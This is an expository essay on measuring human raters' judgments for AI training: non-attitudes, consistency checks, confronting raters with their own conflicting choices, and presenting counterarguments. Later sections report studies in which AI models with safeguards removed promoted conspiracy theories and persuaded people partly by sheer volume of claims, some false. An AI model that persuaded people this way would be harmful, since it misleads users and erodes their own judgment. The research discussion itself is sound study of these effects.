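Some raters may answer inconsistently because they have no opinion on the question. Ghafouri and colleagues trace the study of such non-attitudes to the political scientist Philip Converse, who in 1964 analysed the answers of Americans who had been asked the same policy questions three times over four years. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. Answers four years apart generally agreed no less than answers two years apart, whereas gradual changes of opinion should have made them agree less. The answers to one question, about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electricity, almost perfectly fitted a model in which some people hold a fixed view and everyone else answers at random.

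Under that model, if 65% of people give the same answer twice, then 30% have a fixed view and 70% are guessing, because half of the guessers (35% of everyone) match their earlier answer by chance. A quarter of the guessers, or 17.5% of everyone, would give the same answer three times in a row. More than a third of the people who answered the same way all three times would therefore have no opinion.

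One objection is that the questions may have been bad. Converse replied that people who had shown a particular interest in an issue answered the same questions about it much more consistently. Later researchers proposed a milder explanation, that people hold several conflicting considerations and answer from whichever comes to mind. The same person might say "move" when thinking of the gas and "stay" when thinking of the promise. Neither answer is random, but it is hard to tell this person from someone who is guessing just by repeating the question.

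Ghafouri and colleagues include both possibilities among four kinds of response that raters give. A *non-attitude* carries no information about the rater's values, while a *constructed preference*, put together on the spot from whatever is salient, carries some. A *measurement artifact* results from a failure of the task, as when a rater misunderstands the scale or doesn't read the response. A *genuine preference* reflects a real attitude, though possibly one that is still forming. To tell these apart, they propose checking whether a rater's answers stay the same over time, across equivalent wordings and in different orders, and whether the rater's answers to related questions are consistent with each other. For a two-way choice, consistency over time is the share of repeated items that get the same answer. They suggest counting two scores on a 100-point scale as the same if they are within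 about 15 points of each other.

Ghafouri and colleagues tried out the categories on PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI conversations, using 44 cases in which the same rater had scored identical exchanges at least 15 points apart. One rater gave a routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. Because they selected only inconsistent cases, these counts don't measure how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. The classification also depended heavily on what the exchange was about. They counted a large swing on a greeting as a non-attitude because nobody could plausibly care that much about a greeting. They put none of the four cases involving contested values in that category, and an inconsistent verdict on the care-home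 question probably wouldn't go there either.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent raters changed the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts. They measured inconsistency without repeated questions, since nobody in PluriHarms, the dataset they used, rated the same prompt twice. They took each rater's scores for *different* prompts on one theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided the variance of those scores by the variance expected from an equally large random selection of that rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores vary as much within the theme as across all themes, which they interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

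A rater can also have a high ratio because the prompts on a theme differ in severity. A careful rater who scores a mild prompt 10 and an appalling one 95 will have a higher ratio, and so look less consistent, than one who gives every prompt on the theme about the same score. The 18.6% shows that harm labels depend on which raters a developer keeps, but not that the removed raters would have contradicted themselves. The size of the effect is also uncertain. In simulations with five raters per prompt, the majority label changed for 17 prompts when Ghafouri and colleagues used only the more consistent raters and for 11 when they used only the less consistent ones. They do not explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%.

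### Errors that come back unchanged

Raters can answer every real repeat consistently and still make errors that the repeats don't detect. A rater who takes "helpful" in a sense the experimenter did not intend will probably do so again next month. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest finding such misreadings by interviewing raters about how they understood the criteria, or by checking whether different groups of raters respond differently to the same items. Repeats also miss consistent biases, since a rater who always prefers the longer answer will choose it again three weeks later, even if it has moved to the other side of the screen.

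## Giving raters more thought and showing them their own inconsistencies

An experimenter can give raters a reason to doubt their first answer, without arguing for either side, by showing them two of their own verdicts that seem to conflict. Asking the same question again gives them no such reason. Suppose a rater has chosen the move answer for the daughter. Forty items later, the same rater reads about a son who made the same promise to an equally ill mother, and chooses the answer that keeps her at home. The experimenter shows the rater both verdicts side by side and asks whether the cases differ enough to justify different advice. The rater may change either verdict, both or neither.

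Showing a rater both cases directs their thinking better than telling them to think again. A rater who rereads the daughter's case will probably notice the same things as before, and if they change their verdict, the experimenter can't tell whether the second is better than the first. A rater who sees the pair has to explain what would make home right for the son's mother but wrong for the daughter's. If they find a difference, both verdicts can stand and the experimenter learns a reason for them; otherwise at least one verdict must change. Because the challenge comes from the rater's own judgment, nobody has to write a persuasive case against either verdict.

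Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people choose between lotteries. Economists have proposed rules for consistent choice, called axioms, which people often break. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) reviews tests of whether further thought makes people more consistent. In one, participants made the same 25 choices twice and could then revise some of them. On a scale where 1 means perfect consistency with the standard theory, their average score rose from 0.676 to 0.761, about a quarter of the possible gain. Asking people to write down their reasons has had mixed results. It eliminated the effect of how researchers described the options in one experiment, but only reduced it in three others. It can also make people worse at tasks that depend on insight or feeling, and the care-home question may partly be one of those.

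### Eight rounds of reconsidering retirement plans

Benjamin and colleagues also ran the fullest experiment so far in which people confront their own inconsistencies. They assume that reconsidered choices are closer than first choices to what a person would prefer after full deliberation and without errors of reasoning, which is nearly the definition of an idealized judgment. They acknowledge that this assumption could be wrong, because moving partway towards ideal conditions need not bring someone closer to the ideal choice. A rater who learns how often night carers fail to turn up, but not how often care homes neglect their residents, may end up further from the verdict they would reach with both facts.

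The participants, 596 Cornell University students, made hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. The researchers invited 275 of them back, and 237 returned two to four weeks later to repeat the procedure. In each session the students first made 37 choices, in which the same plans appeared in several formats.

Two of the plans show how a conflict could arise. Both begin with a chance event at even odds. If it goes badly, either plan gives an even chance of having $108,000 or $52,000 to spend each year in retirement. If it goes well, the safer plan pays $150,000 for certain, while the riskier one gives an even chance of $225,000 or $108,000. One screen showed these two stages. Another showed only the overall chances:

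| | $225,000 | $150,000 | $108,000 | $52,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer plan | – | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Riskier plan | 25% | – | 50% | 25% |

The two screens describe the same odds, so a student who cares only about the amounts and their chances should choose the same plan on both. The students who later returned initially contradicted themselves on 26.1% of such pairs.

Students whose choices conflicted saw both choices on a new screen, with a question about whether the situations were different enough for different choices to make sense. Students who said yes gave a reason and kept their choices. Those who thought the choices should match could pick either plan for both situations, keep their original choices after all, or swap both. The program also checked for cycles, in which a student prefers one plan to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Students could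 rank the plans in a cycle or tick a box to refuse. They went through the conflicts, then the cycles, then any conflicts and cycles that remained, for four rounds per session and eight in all.

Students who took part in both sessions resolved 46.0% of the conflicts they saw. By the end of the second session, the share of possible inconsistencies had fallen from 22.4% to 8.4%, and the share of possible cycles from 38.1% to 5.3%. Some of the improvement was lost between sessions, as the inconsistency rate rose from 11.0% at the end of the first to 15.1% at the start of the second.

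Benjamin and colleagues compared the two sessions to check whether students were getting closer to what they wanted or only making their answers consistent. Students who were only making their answers consistent could have settled on different plans in each session. First choices matched across sessions 68.1% of the time and final choices 72.2% of the time, where chance would give about 49%. Most students saw different sums of money the second time, which could justify some changes. Among those who saw the same sums, agreement rose from 72.5% to 77.7%, so even their final choices differed on more than one in five questions. This suggests some real convergence, but much less than one might expect from the fall in inconsistencies.

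The revisions also moved choices slightly towards the riskier plans. Benjamin and colleagues fitted a statistical model that treats every departure from the standard theory as an error. It estimated that the variance of the errors fell by about 70%, while the students' average attitude to risk did not detectably change. Most students were willing to take the risks on offer, so errors mainly led them to choose safer plans than they wanted, and reducing the errors made their choices riskier. If the model is right, choices can shift in one direction without anyone's values changing.

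### The conflicts that students kept

Violations of one axiom, which concerns options a person has already passed up, did not decline. The rate was 13.9% at the start and 14.2% at the end. In these cases, students chose differently at age 50 when they had turned down a safe plan at 35 than when the safe plan had never been available. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that some people may care about what they gave up. But about as many students became more cautious after giving up the safe plan as became bolder, while the obvious version of that theory predicts that they would become bolder. Alternatively, some students may have created new conflicts here while resolving others elsewhere.

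When students left a conflict in place, 57% of the time they said that the situations were different enough, and 25% of the time that some options were equally good. When they revised, 46% of the time they said they had made a mistake at first, and 38% of the time that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both reasons for revising as support for the axiom, but the second is harder to interpret. A student whose preferences changed during the procedure might have ended up with different ones after different questions, which would be path dependence.

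### Whether consistent choices make a fair placebo

People may revise their choices just because they are asked to reconsider them. To measure this, Benjamin and colleagues also showed students about as many pairs of choices that were already consistent and asked the same question about them. Students made only 1.9% of these pairs inconsistent, so being asked to reconsider does not by itself explain the 46.0%.

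Subtracting one figure from the other still wouldn't measure excess revision, partly because a student who guesses that the experimenter wants consistency will change a conflicting pair and leave a consistent pair alone. With this demand effect, the placebo would show almost no revision even if every change to a conflicting pair came from a wish to please. The screen for conflicting pairs may have added to the pressure by saying that the student had chosen one way "but" the other way in another question. Benjamin and colleagues now recommend using "and" instead.

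Conflicting and consistent pairs also differ in difficulty. Suppose half of the questions are easy and half are close calls, and people depart from their usual choice 2% of the time on the easy ones and 40% of the time on the close calls. Two answers to the same question then conflict about 4% of the time on easy questions and 48% of the time on close calls, so close calls make up 92% of the conflicting pairs but only 35% of the consistent ones. People change their minds more readily on close calls, so a placebo of consistent pairs, which are mostly easy questions, will show too little revision.

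A fairer placebo would show raters two verdicts that differ for a good reason. A rater might have chosen the move answer for the mother who leaves the gas on and the stay answer for a woman of the same age who only forgets names. The experimenter would present this pair in the same words as the conflict between the daughter and the son. If raters make the two verdicts match in 15% of such pairs, about that much revision may come from pressure to be consistent. Benjamin and colleagues propose a similar test for lotteries, in which the experimenter gives two different options the same label and sees whether people feel obliged to choose it both times. They also suggest asking people whether they want to change a reconsidered choice back.

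### Choosing a rule and then breaking it

Benjamin and colleagues never stated the axioms to their students, but Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) did in *When Choices Are Mistakes*. Their 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, first saw each axiom as a general rule, drawn with coloured circles. They decided whether to let the rule make a choice for them or to choose for themselves, knowing that either decision might determine their pay. About 85% accepted a typical rule. Participants then answered 33 lottery questions that the researchers had picked to tempt people into breaking the rules. Those who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who had not (30% and 24% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance).

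Finally, participants saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and the choices they had made. One rule was that removing an option you did not choose should not change your choice. Suppose someone picks a 20% chance of $10 over a 40% chance of $6 and a 20% chance of $7, but picks the 40% chance of $6 when the $7 option is removed. The $7 option is clearly worse than the $10 one, and may have made the $10 one look good. Participants could change either choice, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything alone. Across 468 conflicts, they changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, dropped the rule in 13%, left everything alone in 37%, and made some other change in 3%. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the choices participants changed to fit the rule as ones that participants themselves regarded as mistakes.

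Participants might have accepted the rules because they came from an expert, or because a rule saved them the effort of choosing. To test this, Nielsen and Rehbeck added unattractive control rules, each the opposite of an axiom. Under one of them, someone who chooses A over B and B over C should choose C over A. Only about one participant in ten accepted a typical control rule, so people were not agreeing to whatever they saw. When participants broke a control rule they had accepted, they changed their choices to fit it 20% of the time and dropped it 35% of the time. The 20% is a rough estimate of how often people follow a rule just because they are shown it, and it is well below the 47% for axioms. The few people who accepted control rules may be unusual, however. Participants who had accepted both an axiom and its opposite revised choices that broke the axiom 40% of the time, compared with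 19% for choices that broke its opposite.

Even with the control rules, participants may have felt pressure to follow rules that *look* sensible, because they can easily guess which of two opposite rules an economist approves of. Benjamin and colleagues make a related objection, that a simple rule can be too appealing when nothing on the screen reminds people why they might want to break it. Showing them an absurd alternative does not give them such a reason.

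The pooled results also hide large differences between rules. The table shows how participants resolved conflicts with each rule. The last column shows how often they changed their choices to fit the opposite rule, and out of how many conflicts.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed the choice | Dropped the rule | Left both | Changed to fit the opposite rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing an unchosen option changes nothing | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% | 14% of 42 |
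| A over B and B over C means A over C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 0% of 22 |
| Same question, same answer | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% | 43% of 7 |
| Swapping a part that both options share changes nothing | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% | 25% of 8 |
| Mixing both options with the same third lottery changes nothing | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 24% of 29 |
| Take the lottery with the better chance of reaching every amount | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% | 44% of 16 |

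Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed these data one rule at a time. They found that people revised more in favour of the axiom than of its opposite for only the first two rules in the table, and concluded that there is no evidence people regard violations of the other four as mistakes. They then ran an online experiment with 451 participants, testing only the rule about removing an option. It confirmed the original findings for that rule, with smaller effects.

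For some of the other rules, the evidence may be missing because there was too little data. Participants changed their choices in 79% of conflicts with "same question, same answer" and never dropped the rule, but there were only seven conflicts with its opposite for comparison. The doubts about the last two rules in the table are more serious. For the last one, which accounted for 41% of all the conflicts, participants changed their choices less often than they did for its opposite.

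An online study by Nielsen and Rehbeck gives another reason for caution, especially since many raters of AI outputs also work online. They recruited 500 people and tested only the rule about mixing in a third lottery. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts, and to fit the *opposite* rule in 31% too. Without the second figure, the first could have looked like evidence that people were correcting mistakes. Participants who did worse on a test of reflective thinking changed their choices to fit the rule about twice as often as they dropped the rule. Those who did better did each about equally often, so changing the choice isn't necessarily the more thoughtful response.

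### Whether people endorse the remaining conflicts or don't understand them

People who leave a conflict in place may have thought it over and decided that both choices are right, or they may have misunderstood the conflict or be tired. Nielsen and Rehbeck found some signs of fatigue. Participants left 31% of conflicts in place at their first opportunity to resolve one and 40% at their last, a difference that could be due to chance. In a version of the experiment with more conflicts to resolve, the figures were 33% and 65%.

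Poor understanding probably accounts for some of the rest. The last three rules in the table, which participants left broken most often, all involve combining lotteries. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not recognize violations of such rules even when someone points them out. Participants accepted the rule about better chances more often than any other, at 90%, so it seems unlikely that half of the violations were considered rejections of it. In the online study, people who did better on comprehension questions were less likely to leave a conflict in place, relative to dropping the rule.

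Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*. They tested four rules on 237 participants in Bonn and tried to remove the pressure to obey them. They left out the absurd rules, called the others "choice assistants", and showed participants all their choices related to a rule at once, including those that already fitted it. They also displayed the lotteries so that reasons for breaking the rules were easier to see. In one example, lotteries A and B both give a 20% chance of €30, but A gives a 42% chance of €9 and B gives only 38%, so A is slightly better overall. However, the same random number decides both payouts, and one time in five B pays €30 while A pays nothing. Someone who would bitterly regret missing the €30 might reasonably choose B.

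Herweg and colleagues call a violation a mistake if the participant ends up accepting the rule and following it, and intentional if the participant ends up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. Of the 240 cases that fit either definition, 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes.

Part of the disagreement with Nielsen and Rehbeck arises because they look only at people who wanted a rule and broke it, whereas Herweg and colleagues include people who never wanted it. When Herweg and colleagues left those people out, the share of violations counted as intentional fell by about 30 percentage points for every rule. Their definitions also treat inaction as intent. If a participant rejects a rule, breaks it and then clicks through the revision screens without reading them, the violation counts as intentional. It counts as a mistake only if the participant corrects it. In 29% of the intentional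 cases, participants actively dropped a rule they had first accepted, but the other cases could have been counted as intentional without the participant changing anything.

With the original displays, 52% of participants broke the rule about better chances at least once. When Herweg and colleagues showed another 112 people the same lotteries as plain lists of amounts and chances, nobody broke it. The plain lists make the better lottery easy to spot, but they also hide the reason to feel regret, so participants who saw the original displays could have broken the rule because they missed the better lottery or because of regret. For the other three rules, most of the clear violations remained intentional with either display.

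The person may also have no settled ranking for the choices to contradict. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, argue that reasonable people often have incomplete preferences because their values are imprecise or conflict. They cite Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student torn between leaving to fight the Nazis and staying to support his mother. If neither option is better by the student's own values, choosing one today and the other tomorrow need not be an error.

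McKenzie and colleagues also explain how this differs from finding two options exactly equal, which suggests a test for raters. If a rater finds the move and stay answers exactly equal, a small improvement to one, such as a slightly cheaper night carer, should make the rater prefer it. If the rater's values don't rank the two answers, the rater may stay undecided even after the improvement. To check whether a rater has understood a conflict between two verdicts, the experimenter can ask them to explain in their own words why somemight think the verdicts clash. If the rater can do this and still keeps both verdicts, there is much stronger reason to think they endorse them.

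### Using the probe on verdicts about AI answers

In the daughter and son cases, the screen could read: "For the daughter, you chose the move answer, and for the son, you chose the stay answer. Do the cases differ enough to call for different advice?" The rater could then keep both verdicts, change either one or change both, with no option preselected. They should also be able to say that both answers are acceptable in both cases, which avoids the problems of forced choice.

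Raters should also see placebo pairs, both consistent ones and ones where the verdicts differ for a good reason. Nielsen and Rehbeck left placebo prompts out because they take time and attention. But they had control rules to compare against, and an experimenter without such rules needs placebos more. A dozen screens per session, half of them placebos, might be a reasonable compromise. The order should be random, because otherwise fatigue could make the verdicts in the last pairs look firmly held.

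Showing raters their inconsistencies once is not enough, because a rater who changes the verdict on the son's case may create a new conflict with a third case. A second session a few weeks later is even more informative. If 46 of 100 raters make their verdicts match in the first session, the second shows whether they settle on the same answer when they start afresh. Raters who settle on "move" in March and "stay" in April have learned to be consistent within a session, but their judgment on the question is no more stable than before.

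The experimenter should record reasons for keeping verdicts as well as for changing them. "I misread the son's case" suggests noise, while "his mother had a neighbour who could help" may reveal a difference that the experimenter overlooked. Reasons are weaker evidence about demand effects. In the retirement experiment, students attributed fewer than 1% of their revisions to choosing what the experimenters wanted, but people may not notice or admit to such a motive.

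In the lottery experiments, a computer can find every conflict between choices, because the axioms are explicit and anyone can check that two screens describe the same odds. But no calculation shows that the son's case matches the daughter's in every way that matters. Someone has to write the pair and decide what counts as relevant, and raters may reasonably disagree. A rater might think, for instance, that the mother would find it harder to accept help with washing from a son.

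An experimenter could borrow Nielsen and Rehbeck's first step and ask raters in advance whether a promise should count equally whoever made it. A rater who agrees and then treats the two cases differently has broken their own principle. But on Carlsmith's account of reflection, a judgment about a case can overturn a principle, and vice versa. Dropping the principle is therefore as legitimate as changing a verdict, and the experimenter should not count it as a failure to reflect.

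Cycles carry over more easily, because finding one requires no theory about promises or care homes. Suppose a third answer recommends a two-week trial stay in a home. A rater might prefer "move" to "stay" because of the gas, "stay" to the trial because two weeks away would confuse the mother, and the trial to "move" because it compromises the promise without breaking it. Asking the rater to rank all three makes them weigh these considerations together. They should be free to refuse, as the students were. The students' most common reason for refusing was that they did not know which option they preferred.

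This probe doesn't work on raters whose verdicts never conflict. A rater who believes that a promise to a parent overrides everything will choose "stay" for the daughter, the son and everyone else. To challenge that belief, the experimenter needs an objection from outside the rater's own verdicts.

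## Presenting counterarguments

In this probe, the rater gives a verdict, reads the best available argument against it and answers again. A rater who puts promises to parents above everything else, for example, may never have heard a good argument against doing so. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* contrasts the question "Do you prefer A or B?" with "Do you prefer A or B in light of argument S?" Irving and Askell think the second may get better answers because it targets the reasoning behind a preference. For a rater who chose the stay answer, S might be that the mother asked for the promise before she could imagine leaving the gas on, and that a daughter who collapses from exhaustion can't look after anyone.

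Participants who are asked to answer a question again "in light of" a counterargument may infer that the counterargument ought to matter. An experimenter who wants to compare two verdicts on the same question can show the counterargument and then repeat the original question word for word.

### How often opposing reasons change a verdict

*Reasons probably won't change your mind* (Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues, 2018) tested whether reading reasons changes people's decisions in moral dilemmas with two options. Participants made a decision, read reasons for the option they had chosen, reasons for the other option or both, and then decided again. Opposing reasons changed more decisions than supporting reasons did, but the effects were consistently small. Participants were more likely to keep their decision than to change it, whichever reasons they read.

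This resistance could be stability, but it could also be stubbornness. Participants rated the reasons for their own choice more favourably, and Stanley and colleagues think this motivated reading explains part of the resistance. But the ratings may not show bias, since people who choose an option because they find its reasons strongest will naturally rate those reasons highly afterwards.

Beliefs shifted much more in Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, gave their evidence for it, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be true. An AI model then argued against the theory for three rounds, responding to the participant's own evidence, while a control group chatted with the model about something unrelated. In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more than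 in the control group. Everyone had started above the midpoint of the scale, and 27.4% of those who heard the counterarguments ended below it, compared with 2.4% of the control group. If crossing the midpoint counts as a revision, the excess revision over the control group is 25 percentage points.

Conspiracy theories are mostly factual claims, so a believer can learn something that undermines them. A moral dilemma usually comes with its facts already fixed, so counterarguments can add less. The care-home question is partly factual and partly moral. An experimenter could write one counterargument about how often night carers fail to turn up and another about how much a promise should count, then compare how many raters change their judgment after reading each one.

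### Writing and delivering the argument

Whether a verdict survives a counterargument may depend on who writes the counterargument. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people in the UK chat by text with someone arguing for a particular policy. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, these conversations raised agreement by 4.7 points out of 100 when the persuader was an ordinary online worker, 8.3 points when it was an elite competitive debater, and 12.9 points when it was an AI model. Anyone who claims that a verdict is stable therefore has to specify what kind of writer argued against it, and writers of equal skill should argue each side.

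The counterargument should also address the rater's actual reasons. A rater who chose the move answer for the daughter's sake will dismiss an argument about door alarms. The experimenter can ask raters for a one-sentence reason with their first verdict, then choose from a few prepared arguments the one that best addresses it.

Whether raters know who is arguing seems to matter less than one might expect. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,193 Americans that removed features of the conspiracy conversations one at a time. In the first experiment, the standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points, compared with 9.1 points when participants knew beforehand that the AI model would try to change their minds. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about six or seven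 points.

In the care-home test, a rater who reads a rebuttal straight after choosing may conclude that the experimenter thinks the choice was wrong. Telling all raters beforehand that they will read a case against whichever verdict they choose should reduce this demand effect. If the text for one side is labelled "social worker", the text for the other side should be too.

The experimenter must then decide whether the rater can reply to the counterarguments. In the second *Just the Facts* experiment, a single tailored message lowered belief by 11.8 points, a full conversation by 14.6 and a chat about an unrelated topic by 1.4. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found a larger gap on political opinions, where conversation was 41% more persuasive than a fixed message with one model and 52% more persuasive with another. But in a conversation every rater gets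 a different probe, which makes it hard to match the two sides. A fixed text is easier to control and keeps much of the effect.

Fixed texts have one serious weakness, which is that they can't correct a rater's misunderstanding. Irving and Askell encountered this problem in an informal debate about theoretical computer science. The lay judges misunderstood the question and so sided with the debater who was lying, and the honest debater never noticed their mistake. In a second debate, they let a judge ask questions throughout. A rater considering the care-home case might similarly think that the "six more months at home" would be unsupervised. Experimenters could let raters ask factual questions and give everyone the same answers, prepared in advance.

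### What one line of argument reveals about the others

No rater can read every possible argument, so the experimenter has to draw conclusions from a few, as the judge does in Irving and Askell's debate over whether to travel to Alaska or Bali. Red, arguing for Alaska, objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Blue replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks, Red has nothing to add, and Bali wins. Alaska would have won if the debate had ended after Red's objection, so a test that presents counterarguments without allowing replies may overturn judgments that a one-sentence reply could have defended.

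Red could have objected that Bali is too hot. Blue would then have replied that the traveller prefers too hot to too cold. Red would have answered that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and Blue would have pointed out that it is January. The possible exchanges form a tree, and a debate follows one path through it. A skilled Red will have taken the most promising path, so if that path fails, this is evidence that the others would have failed too.

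How strong this evidence is depends on the skill of whoever chooses the path. Suppose there is an even chance that some available argument would change a rater's verdict. If one exists, a skilled writer finds it 80% of the time and a clumsy one 10% of the time. The rater then reads one case and keeps the verdict. Ignoring noise, the chance that an overturning argument still exists is

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%

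if the writer was skilled, and 0.45 / 0.95, or about 47%, if the writer was clumsy. Surviving the clumsy writer's case tells the experimenter almost nothing. To find out which sort of writer they have, experimenters can ask each one to predict which of five arguments will change the most minds, then try all five on separate groups of raters.

Even skilled writers can't raise facts they don't know. If neither writer knows that the only nearby home has no free places, the exchange won't show how that fact would affect the verdict. The exchange is also weaker evidence when the two sides are badly matched, because a much better defender can win with poor replies.

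A more basic limit is that the path shows what would persuade this rater. Irving and Askell expect debate to help strong judges reason better than they could alone, but to reinforce the biases of weak judges. If a rater keeps choosing "stay" out of horror at an institution they once visited, other paths may well lead to "stay" for the same reason, and the agreement between paths would be no evidence about the rater's idealized judgment.

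Experimenters should also limit how many counterarguments they try, because with enough attempts one will seem to work by chance. If a rater has an independent 10% chance of switching by accident after each of 20 worthless arguments, the probability of at least one switch is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Experimenters should fix the number of arguments in advance, perhaps five for each side, and use new raters to retest any that seem to work. They should put equal effort into both sides, because an argument that overturns a verdict may have an equally good reply that restores it.

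### Good reasons and mere persuasion

A rater who switches after reading a counterargument may have been persuaded by a reason they would endorse on reflection, or swayed by the argument's confident tone or length, which they would not count as reasons. Both kinds of switch raise the revision rate equally.

Suppose raters begin evenly split between "move" and "stay". The experimenter randomly assigns a third of them to read a case for "stay", a third to read a case for "move", and a third to read a case for building a new town library. Of those who read a case against their own verdict, 40% switch, whichever verdict they held. Of the others, 10% switch. Support for "move" is then 35% among those who read the case for "stay", 65% among those who read the case for "move", and 50% among those who read about the library.

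These raters move equally towards whichever side someone argues, so their answers "in light of argument S" depend heavily on which S the experimenter picked. The result gives no reason to think they would endorse one answer over the other on reflection. But it doesn't prove they are gullible, since a difficult question can have strong considerations on each side that people overlook in four minutes.

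Showing raters two other texts helps to tell these explanations apart. One is a recommendation without reasons, such as "An experienced social worker advises the other answer." The other is a deliberately bad argument, as long and polished as the real one, whose reasons don't support its conclusion. It might say that the mother should stay at home because her street has won a prize for its gardens. The invented figures below show the share of raters who would switch in two groups that respond identically to the strongest argument against their verdict.

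| What raters read | Raters who weigh reasons | Raters who yield to any argument |
|---|---|---|
| Case for a town library | 10% | 10% |
| Bare recommendation | 14% | 36% |
| Deliberately bad argument | 13% | 38% |
| Best case against their verdict | 40% | 40% |

Real people can resemble the right-hand column. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) asked 1,269 participants whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to save five people from a runaway trolley. Participants first read advice for or against pushing. When the advice was attributed to a "moral advisor" and included an argument, 75% of those advised to push thought it right, compared with 18% of those advised not to. Without the argument, the figures were 78% and 19%. Results were similar when participants knew the advice came from ChatGPT.

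Krügel and colleagues suggest that people accept advice because it offers an easy way out of a dilemma. They did not ask participants for a judgment before giving the advice, so the experiment doesn't measure whether people change their minds, and people who have already given a judgment may be harder to sway. Still, the experiment shows why researchers should not attribute a changed judgment to an argument if a recommendation without the argument would have had the same effect.

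Reasons and evidence mattered more for conspiracy theories. In *Just the Facts*, one version of the AI model was told to persuade people without evidence or reasoning, though it still said that the theory was false. It lowered belief by 3.8 points, about a third as much as the standard version. When the model was told to inform people and not try to persuade them, belief fell by 11.6 points, which was not detectably different from the standard version. These results suggest another control, in which some raters read a flat summary of the counterargument. If the summary changes far fewer verdicts than the original, the original's style probably caused some of the changes.

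But facts can also mislead. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had an AI model argue for or against it. With safeguards removed, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it, much as it did among the raters in the invented example. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false. Participants still rated the arguments *for* the theories as slightly stronger, so raters' opinions of a counterargument are a poor guide to whether it is sound.

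When the model was told to use only accurate claims, arguments for the theories raised belief by just 4.6 points, while arguments against them still lowered it by 11.0. Belief rose less partly because the model ended up arguing against the theory in some conversations. It is therefore worth checking the factual claims on both sides of the care-home question. But a writer can still mislead by selecting true facts, and fact-checking cannot establish how much the promise should count.

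### Asking again without the argument in view

A rater who has accepted a good reason should usually keep the new verdict once the argument is no longer in front of them. The experimenter can test this by asking again some weeks later without showing the argument, and must also ask the placebo group again.

Persuasion experiments differ widely in how long their effects last. In the 2024 conspiracy experiments, belief had not rebounded significantly after ten days or two months. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 36–42% of a conversation's effect on political opinions remained after one month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the effect of the AI conversations had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

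Changes in moral judgments may last longer, but the evidence is thin. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 young adults in Hong Kong rate from 1 to 9 how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. A chatbot then spent five minutes arguing for a more lenient view if the rating was above 5, or a stricter one if it was below 5. Low ratings rose on average from 3.2 to 4.4, and were 4.7 two weeks later. High ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and were 7.0 two weeks later. Conversations on neutral topics produced no average change.

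The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people answer twice. The steady average in the control condition doesn't rule out this drift, because high ratings could have fallen while low ones rose. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled it out, but choosing the direction at random would have avoided the problem. The equivalent precaution in the care-home test is to compare raters who began with "move" only with placebo raters who began with the same answer.

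A lasting change of judgment isn't necessarily sound, since people can remember a misleading argument as well as a good one. A change that fades doesn't show that the argument was bad either, because the rater may have forgotten it. To separate forgetting from reconsideration, the experimenter can ask twice at the retest, first without the argument and then with it. Suppose a rater switched from "move" to "stay" after reading an argument, but answers "move" at the retest. If rereading the argument brings them back to "stay", they probably still find it convincing and had forgotten it. If they keep "move", the argument may have first swayed them through novelty or pressure, or they may have thought of a reply since.

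### Counterarguments written by AI

An AI model can draft a hundred objections in the time a social worker needs for one, and it can respond to the reason each rater gave. Some drafts will include points that none of the human writers would have raised, so a verdict is less likely to survive only because nobody found the right objection.

The same abilities make it easier to move raters by other means. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI models wrote 294 words per reply and the elite debaters 54. When a model had to write at roughly human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it was no more persuasive than coached debaters. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims did. Participants were barely more likely to suspect a persuader of lying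 when more of the claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). Matched texts should therefore have similar numbers of claims as well as similar lengths, and someone other than the rater has to check the claims.

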